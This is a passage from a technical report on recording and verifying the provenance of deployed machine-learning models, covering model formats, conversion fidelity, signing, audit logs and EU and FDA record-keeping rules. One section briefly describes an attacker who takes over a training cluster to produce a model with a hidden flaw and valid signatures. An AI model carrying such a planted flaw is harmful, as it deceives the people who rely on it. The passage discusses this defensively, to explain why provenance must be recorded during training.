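These papers contain little evidence that the systems make models more reproducible. Kandpal and colleagues mainly measured storage and speed, but also checked the model's accuracy on one task. Miao and colleagues measured compression and the time taken to read weights back, partly on a collection of 54 model versions generated by a program. Luo and colleagues reported that merging two lines of development was up to 7.8 times faster with MLCask than with a method that ignored earlier results, and used up to 11.9 times less storage. Porto and colleagues compared Gypscie's features with those of other systems and tested how well it scheduled jobs.

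Toran and colleagues evaluated the accuracy of their transaction labels. They do not report how often comparing code hashes found a mismatch, or whether it ever prevented a wrong prediction.

Storage and speed matter because a team will stop using a system it finds too slow, and low storage costs make it easier to keep old models. But a more relevant experiment would give the records to engineers who had not built the models and ask them to re-run each model, reproduce a sample of its past predictions, then retrain it and measure the churn. Comparing teams that used such a system with similar teams that used only Git would show how much the system helped. Without an experiment like this, the case for these systems rests mostly on what they can record.

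### Whether anyone can reconstruct lost provenance

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that nobody can reconstruct a model's provenance after training. A developer who has lost a program's build log can in principle repeat the build and get a new log, but repeating the training gives different weights. In their view, the original training record is therefore the only authoritative account of where a model came from.

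They also describe a resulting security problem. Suppose an attacker takes over a training cluster and produces a model with a hidden flaw and valid signatures. An investigator who repeats the training on a clean machine will get a different hash, but this does not show tampering, because retraining an honest model would also give a different hash.

The premise that version control of code does not capture a deployed model is too broad. Three of the earlier examples gave identical results when repeated in the same environment. These were the heart-rhythm network, the Colombian employment software and logistic regression with an exact fitting method.

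If training is repeatable, a bank could sometimes recover a lost record by trial and error. Suppose it does not know which of 24 monthly datasets, three versions of the code and two sets of libraries produced its deployed model. There are 24 × 3 × 2 = 144 combinations. If each takes ten seconds to train, the bank can try them all in 24 minutes and look for a model whose hash matches that of the deployed one. A match would be strong evidence, although more than one combination might match, for instance if two versions of the code differed only in a comment.

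The search works only if the bank still has the right dataset, code and libraries. Deterministic training can confirm a guess about how someone made a model, but it can't restore a deleted dataset, reveal a setting that nobody thought to try, or recover the reasons for a choice or the number of discarded runs. For a large network, even a few attempts may cost too much. Cesarano and Monperrus are therefore right to advise recording provenance during training, even for models that anyone could retrain exactly.

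They also suggest ways to check part of a record when exact retraining is impossible. A team can separate the repeatable steps, such as preprocessing, from the training itself and verify those steps by their hashes. If the loan classifier were a neural network trained on a GPU, the bank might never reproduce its weights, but it could still recalculate the mean debt ratio from each monthly dataset and find out which one gave 0.55.

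## Standard model specifications

DVC and MLflow leave it to each team to decide what to record, so two banks using the same tool can have very different records. A model specification removes some of that choice by requiring a team to describe every model with a standard set of fields or express it in a standard file format. Some specifications have support from dozens of software vendors, while others are a few lines that one team has agreed to put in its code.

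### Track Xplorer

Cavallo and Demiralp (2018), researchers at IBM, created a small specification of this kind for classifiers that detect movements, such as walking or tremor, from wearable sensor data. In *Track Xplorer*, they required the code of every classifier to include a standard set of attributes covering the classifier's nature, version and requirements. They wanted data scientists to keep using Git, because a separate version control system for models, such as ModelHub, would have divided the version history between two systems.

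These attributes allowed a program to run each new version without help from the person who wrote it:

1. The program checks the Git repository for new versions of each classifier.
2. When it finds one, it reads the attributes and runs the classifier on the appropriate sensor data.
3. It stores the predictions in a central database, merging similar predictions that follow one another.
4. It adds details from the Git commits, which users can read in the same viewer as the predictions.

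The viewer displays predictions as a track, a row of blocks along a timeline. Each block marks a period when the classifier detected the movement. Users can combine tracks with typed commands. For example, subtracting track B from track A leaves the periods in A but not in B. If A is a classifier's track and B contains labels from people who watched a video of the patient, A − B gives the false alarms and B − A gives the missed movements.

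The same operation finds where two versions of a classifier differ. In a hypothetical 100-second recording, version 1 detects walking at 10–20 and 40–50 seconds, and version 2 detects it at 12–20 and 60–65 seconds.

| Operation | Periods left | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 − version 2 | 10–12 and 40–50 | 12 seconds |
| Version 2 − version 1 | 60–65 | 5 seconds |

The two versions' labels differ for 17 of the 100 seconds, a churn of 17%. Unlike a churn figure, the subtracted tracks show when the labels differ, so the user can play the video at those moments. The versions place the start of the first walk at slightly different times, and only one labels the patient as walking at 40 seconds. Another operator ignores differences in start and end times and leaves only the events missing from one version. The user can then look up the commits and parameters behind each version.

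A team of 14 data scientists, medical experts and business staff used Track Xplorer for most of a project with 25 Parkinson's patients. They compared versions mainly to balance false alarms against missed movements. They also discovered that some of the walking classifier's many apparent false alarms came from the labels, because the patient had walked out of the camera's view, where the annotator could not label anything.

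The evidence for the system is thin because it comes from one project, reported by the system's own developers, with no comparison group. Cavallo and Demiralp did not count versioning errors, so it is unknown whether the standard attributes prevented any. The program looked for changes in the Git repository, so it would have missed a change to a file stored elsewhere. Users could also move a classifier's threshold in the viewer, so anyone who saved a comparison needed to record the thresholds as well as the versions.

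### PMML and PFA

Track Xplorer's attributes describe a classifier that exists only as Python code and needs the right libraries to run. An executable format stores the prediction function itself in a form that different programs can run.

The Predictive Model Markup Language (PMML) is the oldest of the main executable formats. A PMML file is structured text, and a consortium of software vendors called the Data Mining Group maintains the format. Following the structure in the Data Mining Group's *PMML 4.4.1*, a file for the loan classifier could contain:

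- a data dictionary that defines the debt ratio as a number and lists the two outcomes
- a transformation that replaces a blank ratio with 0.45
- a regression model with the parameters −2 and 4
- a rule that flags the application when the probability is at least 0.5
- test records, each with an input and the expected result.

All of this would fit on a page or two, so the bank could commit the file to Git, and a new mean or threshold would appear as a changed line.

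But PMML does not require a team to include its preprocessing. A bank could fill in blanks with a separate program and export only the regression model, which would again leave the mean outside the file. insideBIGDATA's *From PMML to PFA* (2017) notes that preprocessing has historically needed such companion code.

PMML files also omit most information about a model's origins. An optional element called MiningBuildTask can hold the configuration of the training run, but the standard does not define what goes in it, and programs that use PMML files have little reason to read it. For example, the travel technology company Amadeus has a scoring engine that computes predictions from PMML files. According to the company's *PMML Support*, the engine ignores this element and the file's header because scoring does not need them. An error in either could go unnoticed for years. Every PMML file must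 also include a version number, which is easy to misread because it gives the version of PMML, not of the model.

Two scoring engines can even produce different results from the same file, because PMML recommends but does not require choosing the category listed first when two tie. An applicant with a debt ratio of exactly 0.5 has a default probability of exactly 0.5. If the bank left out the threshold rule and relied on the engine to pick the more likely outcome, one engine could flag this applicant and another could let the application through.

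Over 30 vendors and organisations support PMML, according to the Data Mining Group, but support can be partial. The standard defines 19 model types. Amadeus's engine handles three, and Red Hat's *PMML model examples* covers four that work with the company's decision software. The latest specification on the Data Mining Group's website is version 4.4.1, although the home page still lists it as coming soon.

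The same consortium developed the Portable Format for Analytics (PFA). *Deploying analytics with the portable format for analytics (PFA)* (Pivarski, Bennett and Grossman, 2016) introduced it as a language for moving models into working systems. A PMML file mostly supplies parameters for a known type of model, whereas a PFA file is closer to a small program built from standard functions and conditions. Its author can therefore describe a new type of model without waiting for the standard to change. The same program can also include preprocessing and the final decision.

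The Data Mining Group's *What is PFA for?* emphasises safety. A PFA program can only calculate, and cannot read files or use the network, so a bank could replace a model without a new security review. PFA files are also text, so Git can compare two versions line by line. Thirty vendors support PMML, but the group gives no adoption figure for PFA.

### ONNX

Open Neural Network Exchange (ONNX) is the most popular exchange format for neural networks, and it also covers traditional models such as decision trees. An ONNX file contains a graph of mathematical operations and the learned parameters. The file is binary, so Git cannot usefully compare versions line by line. The format currently focuses on computing predictions, according to ONNX's project page. It has no standard place for the training data, training settings or test results.

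*Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 92 engineers who used Hugging Face. About 42% used the ONNX exchange format, and 41% used none. Only 4% of the people contacted gave a valid response, so these percentages are rough.

ONNX's versioning rules distinguish three version numbers, including one for the file format and one for the operator set, which defines what each operation means. Every file must declare both, so a later change to an operator's definition should not affect an old model. ONNX 1.22.0 added operators in set 27, and ONNX's *API Reference* already shows version 1.23.0 with set 28.

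Pinning the operator set does not fully determine what a file means, because the rules allow the project to clarify an ambiguous definition without creating a new operator. LF AI & Data, the foundation that hosts ONNX, announced that ONNX 1.21.0 resolved a long-standing ambiguity in integer division. Before that, two programs could have interpreted the same operator differently.

The third number, which is optional, is the version of the model itself. ONNX recommends a form of semantic versioning in which a new required input increases the major version. A change that significantly affects accuracy but not the inputs or outputs increases only the patch number. A retrained classifier with the same accuracy would not need a new number, even if its churn were high. A bank that uses ONNX should give every artefact its own number or identify it by its hash.

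Programs that run ONNX files also differ in how much of the standard they support. ONNX's backend scoreboard lists the share of the project's unit tests that each program passes. In May 2026, the widely used ONNX Runtime passed 85% and a smaller program called tract passed 33%. The failures probably reflect missing features more than wrong answers, since tract supported only 109 of 201 operators. A missing operator will normally stop a model from running, which is easy to notice.

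### Do converted models keep their predictions?

Most teams train a model in one library and then convert it to an exchange format. The converter replaces the library's operations with equivalents in the new format, but not always one for one. For example, PyTorch has a single function that finds the largest value in each row and its position, while ONNX needs two operators. A mistake in a replacement can produce a file that loads normally but computes something different from the original model.

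Jajal and colleagues examined 200 resolved bug reports about the converters from PyTorch and TensorFlow to ONNX. The converter crashed in 56% of the reports and produced a model that behaved incorrectly in 33%. Because bug reports can't be used to measure how often conversion goes wrong, the team also converted thousands of models and compared their outputs before and after conversion. Behaviour changed in 20 of 1,605 real models from Hugging Face (1%) and in 320 of 3,544 artificial ones (9%). The artificial models contained unusual combinations of operations, which seem to cause many of the faults.

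For the 1% figure, the team counted a model as changed if any output number differed by 10⁻⁷ or more. A difference that small would rarely affect a decision, so the figure is not an estimate of how often labels change. However, the team tested the real models only on sample inputs from the models' owners, so it could have missed faults that affect other inputs.

Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted four image classifiers and one sentiment classifier with four widely used tools, then compared their labels with the originals' on 7,854 images and 1,938 sentences. All 34 conversions that kept the original 32-bit precision reproduced every label. By the calculation used earlier for hosted models, an image classifier with no differences in 7,854 random inputs very probably has a churn below 0.04%.

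Converting a model to 8-bit integers makes it smaller and faster but can also change the labels it assigns. Four of the methods for image classifiers kept accuracy about the same, but each changed more than 1% of the labels. With ONNX Runtime, one popular network's labels changed for 4.07% of the images (about 320), while its accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points, a net loss of about 12 correct labels. As in the retraining experiments, a team that compared only accuracy would have missed nearly all of the changes.

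This kind of conversion also needs data. The tool runs a calibration sample of inputs through the model to measure how large the numbers get, then chooses a scale that fits them into 8 bits. When Rane repeated the conversion with a different calibration sample, the two converted models disagreed on 3.44% of images, although both were made from the same weights with the same method. The model's provenance record should therefore include the calibration sample and the converter's version and settings. It also needs the hash of the converted file, since the server loads that file.

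Where accuracy held up, most of the changed labels were for images that the original model had classified with low confidence. Rane had predicted this for every method, but it did not hold for two small networks designed for phones, whose accuracy collapsed after conversion.

Differences can also arise in the steps that process the network's output. *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (2025) found that agreement was lowest for models that locate objects in pictures. The main causes of disagreement were unsupported operators and differences in how programs ordered results or broke ties.

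Small differences can have larger effects in a system whose outputs influence its later inputs. *When Faster VLA Deployment Changes Closed-Loop Behavior* (2026) tested a robot-control model on two sets of tasks, with 300 attempts at each. On one set, the original succeeded in 56.7% of attempts and the ONNX version in 33.0%. On the other, the rates were 73.3% and 74.0%. The experiment did not isolate the cause of the gap. A loan classifier handles each application separately, so its errors cannot build up in this way.

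For a small tabular classifier, the bank can easily run every past application through both the original and the converted model and look at each changed decision.

### Descriptive records

Executable formats contain little information about where a model came from. Descriptive records are meant to fill this gap. The best known is the model card, which researchers at Google proposed in 2019. It is a short document about a model's intended use, training data and performance, including performance for different groups. Most cards are free text written for people to read.

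The study of Hugging Face by Ajibode and colleagues showed that many model cards are incomplete. *MRM3* (Čop, Bertalanič and colleagues, 2025) cites two other studies of the site that found little information about datasets, biases and licences. *Metadata Representations for Queryable ML Model Zoos* (Li, Hai and colleagues, 2022) reported that the commercial registries Amazon SageMaker, AzureML and MLflow required only a name and a version.

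Čop and colleagues propose MRM3, a machine-readable alternative to the model card with standard fields for a model's design, training settings, datasets, hardware, test results and energy use. They filled in the fields for 22 models that estimate a device's location from wireless signals, then loaded the records into a database that links each model to its dataset and design. A user could then search for the models that consume the least energy, which is difficult with free-text cards.

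The program supplied with MRM3 checks whether a record has the right structure, but it cannot check whether the contents are true. MRM3 identifies a dataset by details such as its name, date, version and size. If someone corrected a few labels and forgot to update the date and version, all four could stay the same, but a hash of the dataset would reveal the change.

Croissant is a similar format for datasets, and Hugging Face has adopted it. A Croissant file lists a dataset's files and columns and can include a hash for each file. A model's record could refer to a Croissant file instead of giving only the dataset's name.

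PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, is a vocabulary for describing the links between these items. It has three basic classes, connected by standard relations: entities, such as a dataset or a model file; activities, such as a training run; and agents, such as a person or program. A PROV record could link a training run to the dataset and Git commit it used and to the weight file it generated, information that is missing from AraBERT's history.

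PROV is not specific to machine learning, so it does not define which details a team must record. In *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026) specify these details in checkable requirements, such as "the pipeline shall save the training dataset". They tested this approach on a linear regression, using the Python library yProv4ML to write PROV records. They then repeated the recorded steps in Microsoft Excel, removing the empty rows, rescaling the input and fitting the line, and got the same function as the original program.

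Rebuilding the model in different software tests a record much better than checking that every field is filled in. Rebuilding worked here because linear regression, unlike a neural network, has a single best solution.

### Packages and bills of materials

A description can stop matching the model it describes when the two are stored in separate files. ModelPack, a specification that the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) accepted as an early-stage project in 2025, packages them together in the same storage format as container images. A short file called a manifest lists the hash of each part of the package, such as the weights, the code and the documentation, and the hash of the manifest identifies the whole package. A Git commit works in much the same way, but a package can hold very large files and be sent directly to a server.

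If the bank packaged its parameters, mean, threshold and lock file together, one hash would identify all of them. But the package would accurately record the deployed classifier only if the server used its contents instead of still reading the threshold from a database.

A bill of materials lists components without including them. Software companies use these lists to find out which of their products contain a faulty library. Of the two main formats, CycloneDX added machine-learning models in version 1.5, in 2023, and SPDX added fields for AI systems and datasets in version 3.0, in 2024. One SPDX field gives the threshold used to calculate a performance metric, but the server may use a different threshold.

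The ONNX project publishes such a list for ordinary software. Since version 1.22.0, its Python package has included a CycloneDX file that lists the package's components. The release notes also include a fix for a download that lacked the file and a change that inserts protobuf's actual version and hash into the list for each build. Even an expert team needed several attempts to get the list right, which is a good reason to generate it from the finished build instead of writing it by hand.

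The hashes in a package or bill of materials show that the files match the list of files it contains. Establishing who made the list requires a signature, and the hashes do not show whether the training data described there produced the model.

### Coverage compared

The table shows which parts of a deployed classifier each specification covers. "Included" means the file or package contains the item itself, and "described" means the specification has a place for information about it. A dash means the specification has no dedicated place for the item, although a team could often add a note about it.

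| Specification | Learned parameters | Preprocessing and threshold | Training data | Training settings | Environment | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMML | Included | Optional | Sample only, optional | Free-form, optional | – | Described |
| PFA | Included | Optional | – | – | – | – |
| ONNX | Included | Optional | – | – | Operator versions only | – |
| Model card | – | Described | Described | Described | – | Described |
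| MRM3 | – | – | Described | Described | Hardware only | Described |
| Croissant | – | – | Described | – | – | – |
| W3C PROV | Described, if recorded | Described, if recorded | Described, if recorded | Described, if recorded | Described, if recorded | Described, if recorded |
| ModelPack | Included | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| SPDX and CycloneDX | Listed | Described | Listed | Described | Listed | Described |

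Even the rows without dashes depend on what a team chooses to enter. To re-run a past decision, the bank would need an executable format or a package, because a description of a model cannot make predictions. To retrain the model, it would need the data and settings, which the executable formats mostly leave out. To do both, the bank would have to combine at least two specifications, for instance by committing a PMML file to Git with a PROV record of the training run.

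### Do standards hold back new methods?

A standard format can express only the models that its authors anticipated. The Data Mining Group itself criticizes PMML for this, writing that even a modest extension requires a new version of the standard, which can take years to adopt. PMML lets vendors add their own elements, but other vendors' engines may not support them, so a file that depends on them is no longer portable.

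ONNX avoids long waits by changing often. By 2023, it had gone through 18 operator sets, with 149 additions and 217 updates. Every converter and runtime has to be updated to match these changes. Jajal and colleagues tested whether larger updates led to more converter failures. They found only a weak correlation of 0.34 and concluded that updates were not an important cause of failures. With so few releases to compare, though, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

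The criticism matters most for teams that invent new kinds of model. A bank that uses logistic regression or decision trees would lose little by adopting PMML, which has standard elements for both. The criticism also doesn't apply much to descriptive records and packages, which do not have to express the prediction function. A team can put any file in a package and give it a hash.

### Will anyone check the record?

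More seriously, people may fill in specifications that nobody reads. A program that checks only whether a field contains text would accept "an unknown dataset" as a description of the training data. The scoring engine that ignores MiningBuildTask would run just as well if the element described a different model.

Supporters of standards can reply that software should fill in most of the fields. Heredia, López García and colleagues (2025), in *AI4EOSC*, describe a platform for European researchers that does this by collecting information its components already produce during development, training and deployment, and converting it into PROV records. Researchers do not have to change their programs or write the records themselves, but the records contain only what the components expose. Heredia and colleagues contrast this with yProv, which can record individual transformations of the data but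 needs closer integration with the training program.

Software can also test part of the record. PMML's test records serve this purpose, as the Data Mining Group's *PMML 4.3* explains. The team that creates a file adds some inputs and their expected results, and the organisation that receives it can run the inputs and compare. A category must match exactly. A number must fall within a set proportion of the expected value, by default one part in a million:

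expected × (1 − 10⁻⁶) ≤ result ≤ expected × (1 + 10⁻⁶).

The standard recommends including records with missing values, which is good advice for the loan classifier. For a blank debt ratio, the expected probability is 0.450166. If someone replaced the mean with 0.55, the result would be 0.549834 and the test would fail. The bank would need to store enough digits, because the correct model would fail against an expected value of 0.450. The bank should also use invented applicants, since real ones would put private financial data in a file meant for sharing.

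These tests are optional for both sides, and a scoring engine can ignore them. People can also make mistakes when checking. The standard's explanation of the tolerance gives two ranges for the same example, one ten times as wide as the other.

Rane's results suggest that the test records should include cases close to the decision threshold, where conversion changes the most labels. Suppose a conversion changes 4% of decisions, all among the 10% of applicants closest to the threshold. A random applicant then has a 4% chance of revealing the change, and the bank would need 74 of them for a 95% chance of detecting it. Among the closest 10%, 40% of decisions change, so six applicants would be enough. The bank should still include some random cases, because a serious fault can affect applicants far from the threshold, as happened with the two phone networks.

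Published test cases could have exposed the scoring errors in PATTERN, the prison risk tool, such as the doubled values for women's criminal history. Its developers could have used their analysis code to score a few invented prisoners and published the results with the tables. Anyone could then have scored the same prisoners on the Bureau's sheet and compared the results.

The same test would have missed the error in the definition of age, because an invented prisoner aged 35 gets the same points whether the developers trained the tool on age at assessment or age at release. To find that error, someone had to compare the definition with the program that prepared the training data. Software also cannot supply the reason for choosing a threshold or judge whether the labels were right. A sensible specification would require the fields that software can fill in, and keep the handwritten ones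 few enough for a reviewer to check each against the code and data.

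## What auditors can check and what the rules require

Suppose a loan applicant complains that the bank wrongly flagged an application two years ago, and an auditor working for the bank, a regulator or a court has to investigate. The auditor could learn what the bank believes it deployed from a complete model specification, but would need files and logs that the bank saved at the time to check whether the specification is right.

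### Four questions for an auditor

| Question | Minimum record | If only the code commit survives |
|---|---|---|
| Which model made this decision? | A log entry from the time of the decision that identifies the model artefact, the preprocessing values and the threshold | The auditor knows the program but not the numbers it used |
| Can the bank re-run the decision? | The artefact, those values, the application as received, the original result and a working copy of the environment | There is no model to load |
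| Can the bank retrain the model? | The training data, code, settings, seeds and environment | The training program has no data to read and may no longer run |
| Does the published evaluation belong to the model in use? | The hash of the tested model, the test set, the predictions, the threshold and the definition of each metric | The score could have come from any model trained with that code |

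The record should include the original result so that the auditor can check everything else against it. Suppose the bank re-runs the disputed application with the mean of 0.45 and the threshold of 0.5 listed in its documentation. The classifier returns a probability of 0.450 and does not flag the application, but the log shows that the bank flagged it. If the log also contains the original probability, the auditor can narrow down the cause. A stored value of 0.450 means the threshold was different, and a stored value of 0.550 means the mean was different.

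The auditor answers the last question in the table by comparing the hash of the tested model with the hash of the model in use. Even if the hashes match, the test may have used inputs that were prepared differently, as happened with PATTERN. The bank can avoid this by sending its test cases through the same program that handles real applications.

### Proving which model ran

A hash of the model artefact would miss changes to a mean or threshold stored elsewhere. The bank can cover these by combining several values into one identifier:

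D = H(h₁, h₂, t, h₃, c).

H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The inputs are the hash of the artefact (h₁), the hash of the file of preprocessing values (h₂), the threshold (t), the hash of the container image (h₃) and the code commit (c). The four combinations of mean and threshold in the loan example share one commit but have different values of D. The server should calculate D from the values it has loaded rather than copy it from a deployment form.

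A hash identifies a file but does not show who approved it, so the bank can also sign the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check this digital signature but cannot create one. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a specification and software for signing models. The software hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. It saves the signature in a separate file, so the model does not change. Developers can use their own keys or Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an online identity, such as a work email account, and records the signature in a public log.

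The signature alone does not prove when the bank signed the model. A dishonest bank could train a new model after the complaint, sign it and present it as the old one. To rule this out, the auditor needs a timestamp from someone outside the bank or an entry in a public log, made before the complaint in either case.

A decision log links the model to individual applicants. Each entry should contain the time, the application as received, D, the score and the result. The bank can make later edits visible by chaining the entries:

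eᵢ = H(rᵢ, eᵢ₋₁),

where rᵢ is the i-th entry and eᵢ₋₁ is the chain value after the entry before it. If someone edits entry 100, e₁₀₀ and every later value change. The bank could recalculate the whole chain to hide the edit, so it should regularly send the latest value to an outsider, such as its auditor. Chaining doesn't reveal a decision that nobody logged in the first place. To find those, the auditor can compare the log with the letters that the bank sent to applicants.

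All of this still relies on the bank's server to report D honestly. Hardware-backed attestation is meant for auditors who do not want to rely on the server. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and hash the software loaded there. The auditor sends a random number, and the processor signs the number and the hash with a key that the chip maker has certified. The random number stops the bank from reusing an old reply.

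This hash normally covers the program that starts in the protected area but not a model that the program loads later. The program must therefore hash the model artefact and include the result in the signed report, and the auditor has to inspect the program to confirm that it does. The auditor also has to trust the hardware. The 2025 paper TEE.fail showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract attestation keys with cheap equipment. A bank under audit has physical access to its own servers, so attestation is weakest there. Attestation is more useful for hosted models, because a provider could use it to prove which artefact produced a response, which black-box tests cannot do.

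### What Modelstamp checks

Modelstamp, Dhekne's tool, does part of this work for models saved from Python. Common Python formats for saved models can run code as soon as someone opens the file, so checking afterwards may be too late. Modelstamp checks the record's signature, if there is one, then the file's size and hash, and then the environment before opening the model. If the recorded hash does not match, it does not load the file. If a library version has changed, by default it gives a warning and loads the model anyway, so an auditor should ask whether the bank changed that setting or kept the warnings.

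In ten of Dhekne's 14 test scenarios, a library that Modelstamp treats as relevant to the model changed between saving and checking (for example, scikit-learn from 1.5.1 to 1.5.2, or XGBoost from 2.1.3 to 3.0.2). Modelstamp named the right library in all ten and correctly reported nothing in the other four.

These tests confirm that the software follows its own rules, but they do not measure how often the rules miss a change that matters. Modelstamp records the versions of only nine packages, excluding PyTorch, and does not record GPU drivers. It also ignores the data-handling library pandas when it checks a scikit-learn model. If the bank's server used pandas to fill in blank debt ratios, a pandas upgrade could change decisions without a warning.

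Dhekne also tested eight ways of tampering with a saved model or its record. The tool's optional signature uses one secret key for both signing and checking.

| What changed after saving | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The model file | Rejected |
| The hash in the record | Rejected |
| A signed model and record, replaced with an unsigned pair | Rejected |
| A signed model and record, replaced with a pair signed with an untrusted key | Rejected |
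| An unsigned model and record, both replaced | Accepted |
| The description of the model in an unsigned record | Accepted |
| A signed pair, replaced by someone who has the secret key | Accepted |
| A signed pair, replaced with an older signed pair | Accepted |

Dhekne had predicted all eight outcomes from the tool's design. An auditor should pay most attention to the four accepted cases, because bank employees would have the best opportunity to cause them. The last of the four could also happen by accident, if an engineer restored last year's model during an outage. The old model's signature would still be valid, so the auditor also needs a list of which version the bank had approved on each date.

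Such checks take too little time to justify skipping them. Checking a 1 GiB file took 3.3 seconds and checking a 10 MiB file took 0.03 seconds, and most tabular classifiers are smaller than that.

### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the holder of a key signed a particular file and that the file has not changed since. It does not show that the documentation is true. If the bank signs a model together with a statement that it used the March data, but an engineer actually used the April data, the hashes and the signature will still be valid. They may even make the false statement look more trustworthy.

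The auditor can test the statement by recalculating the mean debt ratio from the March data or, if training is exactly repeatable, by retraining the model and comparing hashes. Attestation can also cover training. The protected program hashes the data and code as it reads them, then signs a statement that identifies the resulting artefact. This would show which data was used, but not whether the labels were correct or whether the bank had left out inconvenient cases.

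### The legal argument about nondeterminism

These checks all concern one trained model. Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022) argue in *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* that the law should also consider the other models the same training process could have produced.

Cooper and colleagues observe that legal writing about machine learning mostly deals with individual decisions and the error rates of particular models. But across many training runs of the same code, each applicant has a distribution of possible scores. Two applicants' distributions can overlap, so that some models would separate the two and others would treat them alike. Once the lender chooses a model, each applicant's score is fixed. Cooper and colleagues accept that courts can examine that score and the harm it caused, but they want courts to also ask whether the process is consistent enough to justify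 using any model it produces.

Their main evidence is a 2021 study by Qian and colleagues, who repeatedly trained models with the same data, procedure and seed. Measures of fairness varied by up to 12.6% between runs. In some cases, one model met a US legal standard for fairness and another from the same process did not.

Cooper and colleagues also reject applying the phrase "code is law" to machine learning. Legal scholars use the phrase to mean that software can regulate behaviour much as laws do, and they usually have in mind programs with fixed if-then rules. When judges reach inconsistent decisions, people can demand reasons and appeal, but they can do neither with a training run.

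The argument is convincing about the fairness of a process. It is less convincing in its claim that probability theory can describe randomness such as the choice of training examples, but not variation caused by hardware and software. The retraining experiments described earlier measured GPU variation by counting how often predictions changed, and a bank could do the same on its own machines. The caution is still useful when hardware changes, because frequencies measured on one type of GPU may not apply to another.

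A lender could retrain its classifier until a version passes a fairness test, whether or not it means to deceive anyone. Suppose a rule requires the approval rate for one group to be at least 80% of the rate for another. Across retrained versions of the lender's classifier, this ratio is normally distributed with a mean of 77% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Each version then has about a 7% chance of passing. If the lender trains 20 versions, it has a 75% chance of getting at least one that passes, and it can deploy that version with a valid signature and a genuine test report. To discover that most versions fail, the auditor would need to know the number of training runs or be able to repeat them.

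### When an auditor needs to retrain

If the bank kept the artefact, the auditor can identify it, re-run the decision and check the published evaluation without retraining anything. Running the lender's classifier on new applicants would also help to show whether it really treats the two groups more equally or only did so by chance on the test set.

An auditor has to retrain the classifier to answer questions about models that the bank did not deploy. For example, an applicant may want to know whether the decision was arbitrary, meaning that an equally accurate version would often have produced the opposite decision. The auditor could retrain the classifier 100 times and count the approvals, which would estimate the share of approvals with a margin of error of at most about 10 percentage points. This requires the data and the training procedure, but the runs do not have to reproduce the original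 artefact exactly.

The auditor may also want to know whether faulty training records caused the decision. If training is random, a fair test compares several runs with the faulty records to several without them. After a single retraining without the records, a changed decision could come from the new run instead of the removed records.

Only one of these uses, checking a model's claimed origin by comparing hashes, requires exact repetition. A bank that can keep only some of its records should therefore save the artefact, the inputs and the decision log first, then the training data, and then whatever is needed for a bit-for-bit repeat.

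### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed record-keeping duties of the rules compared here, but those for high-risk systems, such as systems that assess people's creditworthiness, do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or in access to essential services, and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into regulated products.

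From then on, Article 11 will require the provider, usually the developer, to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, the versions of relevant software, a description of the training data and its origin, and signed and dated test reports. Article 18 requires the provider to keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. The Act does not expressly require the provider to keep the training data or the model artefact for that long.

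Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. It leaves the contents of the log fairly open, except for systems that identify people remotely from faces or other biometric data, which must log the input that led to a match. A credit classifier's log could therefore comply with Article 12 without containing the credit application or the model's hash. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Financial institutions keep theirs under the rules for financial records, which may require longer. Other organisations could have deleted the log by the time someone complains a year later, although the description of the system would be kept for another nine years.

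The amendments do not change these articles on logging and retention, but they do change who may use a simplified version of the documentation. Small and medium-sized companies and a new category of slightly larger ones can fill it in, and the bodies that assess high-risk systems must accept it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", which is a fair description as far as record-keeping is concerned.

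The Act requires a new assessment when a new version is a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

The definition does not mention churn, so a retrained credit classifier that changes the result for one applicant in twenty might not need a new assessment if its accuracy is unchanged and it satisfies the same requirements. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 could meet the definition if it made the documented error rates wrong. The bank can decide either case only if it has measured both versions, so it needs the old artefact as well as the new one.

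A bank that buys a credit model and retrains it on its own customers' data may become the provider, with all of a provider's duties, if the retraining is a substantial modification. The amended Article 25 requires the original supplier to help by handing over sufficient technical documentation, describing known failures and giving access for testing. A supplier can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. That exception is of little use to a supplier selling a credit model, which is already high-risk.

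### Change control plans for medical devices

US law also lets medical device manufacturers get approval for changes in advance. They normally need a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change, which would make frequent retraining impractical. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, so the manufacturer can make the planned changes without another submission.

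In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan for changing AI software have three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and release the update. The FDA also recommends that the plan specify whether an update will be the same everywhere or differ between sites. This information would be useful for a model like version 2 of Epic's sepsis tool, which each hospital trains on its own patients.

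The plan describes future versions but does not record each one. For those records, the FDA relies on its general quality rules, under which manufacturers keep records for the expected life of the device and for at least two years after release. IEC 62304, a software standard that the FDA recognises, more specifically calls for manufacturers to archive released software and document the procedure and environment used to create it. A manufacturer that follows the standard would keep the model artefact as part of the software. The standard predates the current use of machine learning and does not clearly cover the training data.

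### US bank supervisors

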